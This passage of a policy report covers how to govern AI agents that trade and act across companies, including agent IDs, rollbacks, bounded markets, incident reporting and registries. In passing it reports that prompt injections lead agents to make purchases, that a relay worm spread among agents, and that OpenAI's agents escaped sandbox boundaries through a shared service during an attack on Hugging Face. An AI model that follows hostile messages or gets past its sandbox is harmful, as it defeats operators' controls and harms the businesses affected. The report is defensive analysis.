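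Agents also need a reason to use the separate entrance. Chan and colleagues suggest making it faster and easier to use than the human website. They warned in 2025 that this advantage might not last, because agents were getting better at using websites made for people. In 2026, Anthropic's agent filled in a police tip form without difficulty.

The rollbacks they propose, which undo an agent's actions, work best for changes to records, such as an employee's pay. A company can use rollbacks internally even if no other company adopts them, whereas an ID is useful only if others recognise it. When a transaction involves two companies, both have to accept the rollback. An auditor might certify that a prompt injection had caused a purchase, but the marketplace would need a way to reject false claims from buyers who had changed their minds.

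### Markets with controlled boundaries

Another approach is to design the market in which agents trade. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies such markets by whether they were planned or arose on their own, and by how freely they connect to the human economy. The current path is likely to lead to an unplanned market with open boundaries. The alternative is to build a market with a boundary. Higher-risk sectors may require agents to be tested in a closed market first.

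*Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper from Google DeepMind, gives another reason to supervise whole markets. It argues that human-level general ability might appear in a group of specialised agents before any single model has it. Testing each agent separately would then miss it. The paper recommends closed or partly closed markets with audits, reputation scores and human oversight.

A closed market would contain a price crash, but it would also prevent most useful work. For example, the shop's payments agent could not send a customer £40. In a partly closed market, agents could negotiate freely while real payments waited to be checked. This would limit financial losses, but only if the boundary held, and agents got past the boundary of OpenAI's sandboxes through a shared service.

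A boundary also doesn't make the market inside it fair. The Gradient Institute cites experiments in which more capable agents negotiated significantly better deals. The owners of those agents could spend the profits on more computing power and increase their lead. The operator of the market would therefore have to watch for growing concentration as well as for sudden failures.

### Failures that no party can handle alone

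In July 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government institutes and academics, published a consensus on AI safety research after a meeting in Singapore in May. They agreed that no single party can detect and limit failures that arise when agents interact across many organisations.

They recommended that developers set rules for how agents delegate tasks and share information, and that companies that deploy agents test for behaviour that appears only when agents interact. Both need to cooperate on tests of separate systems that share a model, a tool or a service, because one flaw could affect all of them at once.

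This conclusion is based on expert agreement rather than on data about how often such failures happen. The July attack supports it, though, because Hugging Face had no way to stop OpenAI's agents at their source.

Stopping a worm that had spread through several shared services would be harder. The Gradient Institute points out that the operators would have to halt activity on many platforms and reverse changes in several registries, and no organisation has brought them together to plan this. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that interrupted other companies' business to stop an outbreak. Without that protection, an operator might hesitate during the few minutes when a halt would help most.

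### Why reporting deadlines cannot contain an outbreak

Some laws require AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours from January 2027. Microsoft's relay worm circulated for about twelve minutes, so even the New York deadline is about 360 times as long. The attack on Hugging Face was slower, but it still spread from one server to several groups of machines well within both deadlines.

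The deadlines also start only once a developer knows about an incident. OpenAI took 29 days to tell the Australian agency about the Medicare breach after recording it. A 72-hour deadline would have cut that delay by 26 days and a 15-day deadline by 14, but neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach.

Reports can still help organisations that the incident has not reached. For example, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began a search that uncovered similar incidents in its own tests.

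*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that public databases mostly record harm that is already public, while companies keep quiet about failures they discover internally. These smaller failures may be the most useful for prevention, because they show what goes wrong before serious harm occurs. The Singapore consensus gives the example of competing aircraft manufacturers, which already pool accident data.

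An automatic warning between operators would be much faster than a legal report. It could contain only the hostile message or the name of the compromised tool, and a fuller account could follow. But if receiving systems acted on every warning, an attacker could send false ones to shut down a competitor. Receiving systems would therefore need to verify the sender and limit their automatic response, for example to holding matching messages for ten minutes.

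### Privacy, power and cost

Identity systems reduce anonymity. Chan and colleagues warn that this could discourage whistleblowers and endanger people whom someone wants to expose. Attackers could also use a leaked record of an agent's activity to learn which services it often uses and plant hostile text there. One safeguard is for an intermediary to hold the owner's identity and release it only when necessary, such as for legal action. For many purposes, it is enough to confirm that some real person is responsible.

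Companies have similar concerns about sharing records with each other, but they do not always have to share everything. In a 2025 trial run by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection by exchanging patterns instead of customer data.

Registries also give power to whoever runs them, because withdrawing an agent's ID can exclude its owner from every market that requires one. In 2026, China's internet regulator called for a central registration platform that would hold each agent's developer, declared abilities and certificates. Investigators could search one registry more easily than many, but a mistake or political pressure at that registry would affect everyone. Several competing registries would spread the power, but they would have to recognise one another's IDs. The Gradient Institute warns that the systems of large suppliers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google may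 not work together, which could tie customers to one supplier.

Fixed costs burden small firms most. If certification and record-keeping cost $20,000 a year, they add 20 cents to each refund for a shop that handles 100,000 refunds a year, but $20 for one that handles 1,000. The smaller shop might do better to avoid agents. Free public services could reduce this burden. Let's Encrypt, for example, issues free certificates for secure websites, and such certificates are now almost universal. No comparable issuer exists for agents, and nobody has agreed to pay for one.

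### Agents that do not register

No shared ID system will cover every agent. A commercial platform can issue IDs to the agents that run on it, but people who run OpenClaw on their own computers have no comparable issuer. Attackers have a reason to avoid registering or to register under a false name.

A service could refuse agents without an ID, but an agent can pretend to be a human customer. The puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs are increasingly unreliable. Agents often click and type faster than people, which can help a service detect them, but an attacker can slow an agent down. Strict checks would also turn away some real customers.

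Linking access to risk is more practical. The refund shop could let an unregistered agent check an order's status but require a verified owner before it pays a refund. An attacker could still send hostile text in a status request, so the shop would have to keep its internal defences. It would need them for registered agents too, because an ID does not prevent someone from hijacking an agent.

### What companies have built so far

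By August 2026, companies had built some parts of these systems, mainly for identification and payments. The table draws on the Gradient Institute's review:

| Proposal | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Technical standards, and IDs that work on particular platforms | An issuer that most platforms trust |
| Agent payments | Services from Mastercard, Visa and Stripe | Similar checks for actions other than payments |
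| Registries | Small public lists, and a larger project at MIT | Reliable checks of the agents and tools on the lists |
| Reputation scores | Early designs | A working system that resists fake identities and inflated praise |
| Joint testing | Shared test environments under development | A permanent one that many organisations can enter |
| Halting and undoing actions across platforms | Similar methods within single markets and registries | Common procedures and legal protection |
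| Markets with controlled boundaries | Written proposals | Any large-scale use |
| Incident sharing | Databases of public incidents | A way to share failures that companies find internally |

None of the measures in the middle column can stop an outbreak that spreads across several companies. The Gradient Institute argues that shared halts and monitoring will be much cheaper to build now than after many agents depend on systems without them. Until these shared controls exist, each organisation has to rely mainly on its own limits and on agreements with the companies it deals with directly.

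Mastercard's Agent Pay is among the most developed examples. Since January 2026, some Australian bank customers have been able to let an agent buy things for them. The shop, its bank and the customer's bank can all see that an agent made the purchase, which should make disputes easier to investigate. They still can't tell from the payment whether the agent was following its owner's wishes or a hostile message it had read elsewhere.
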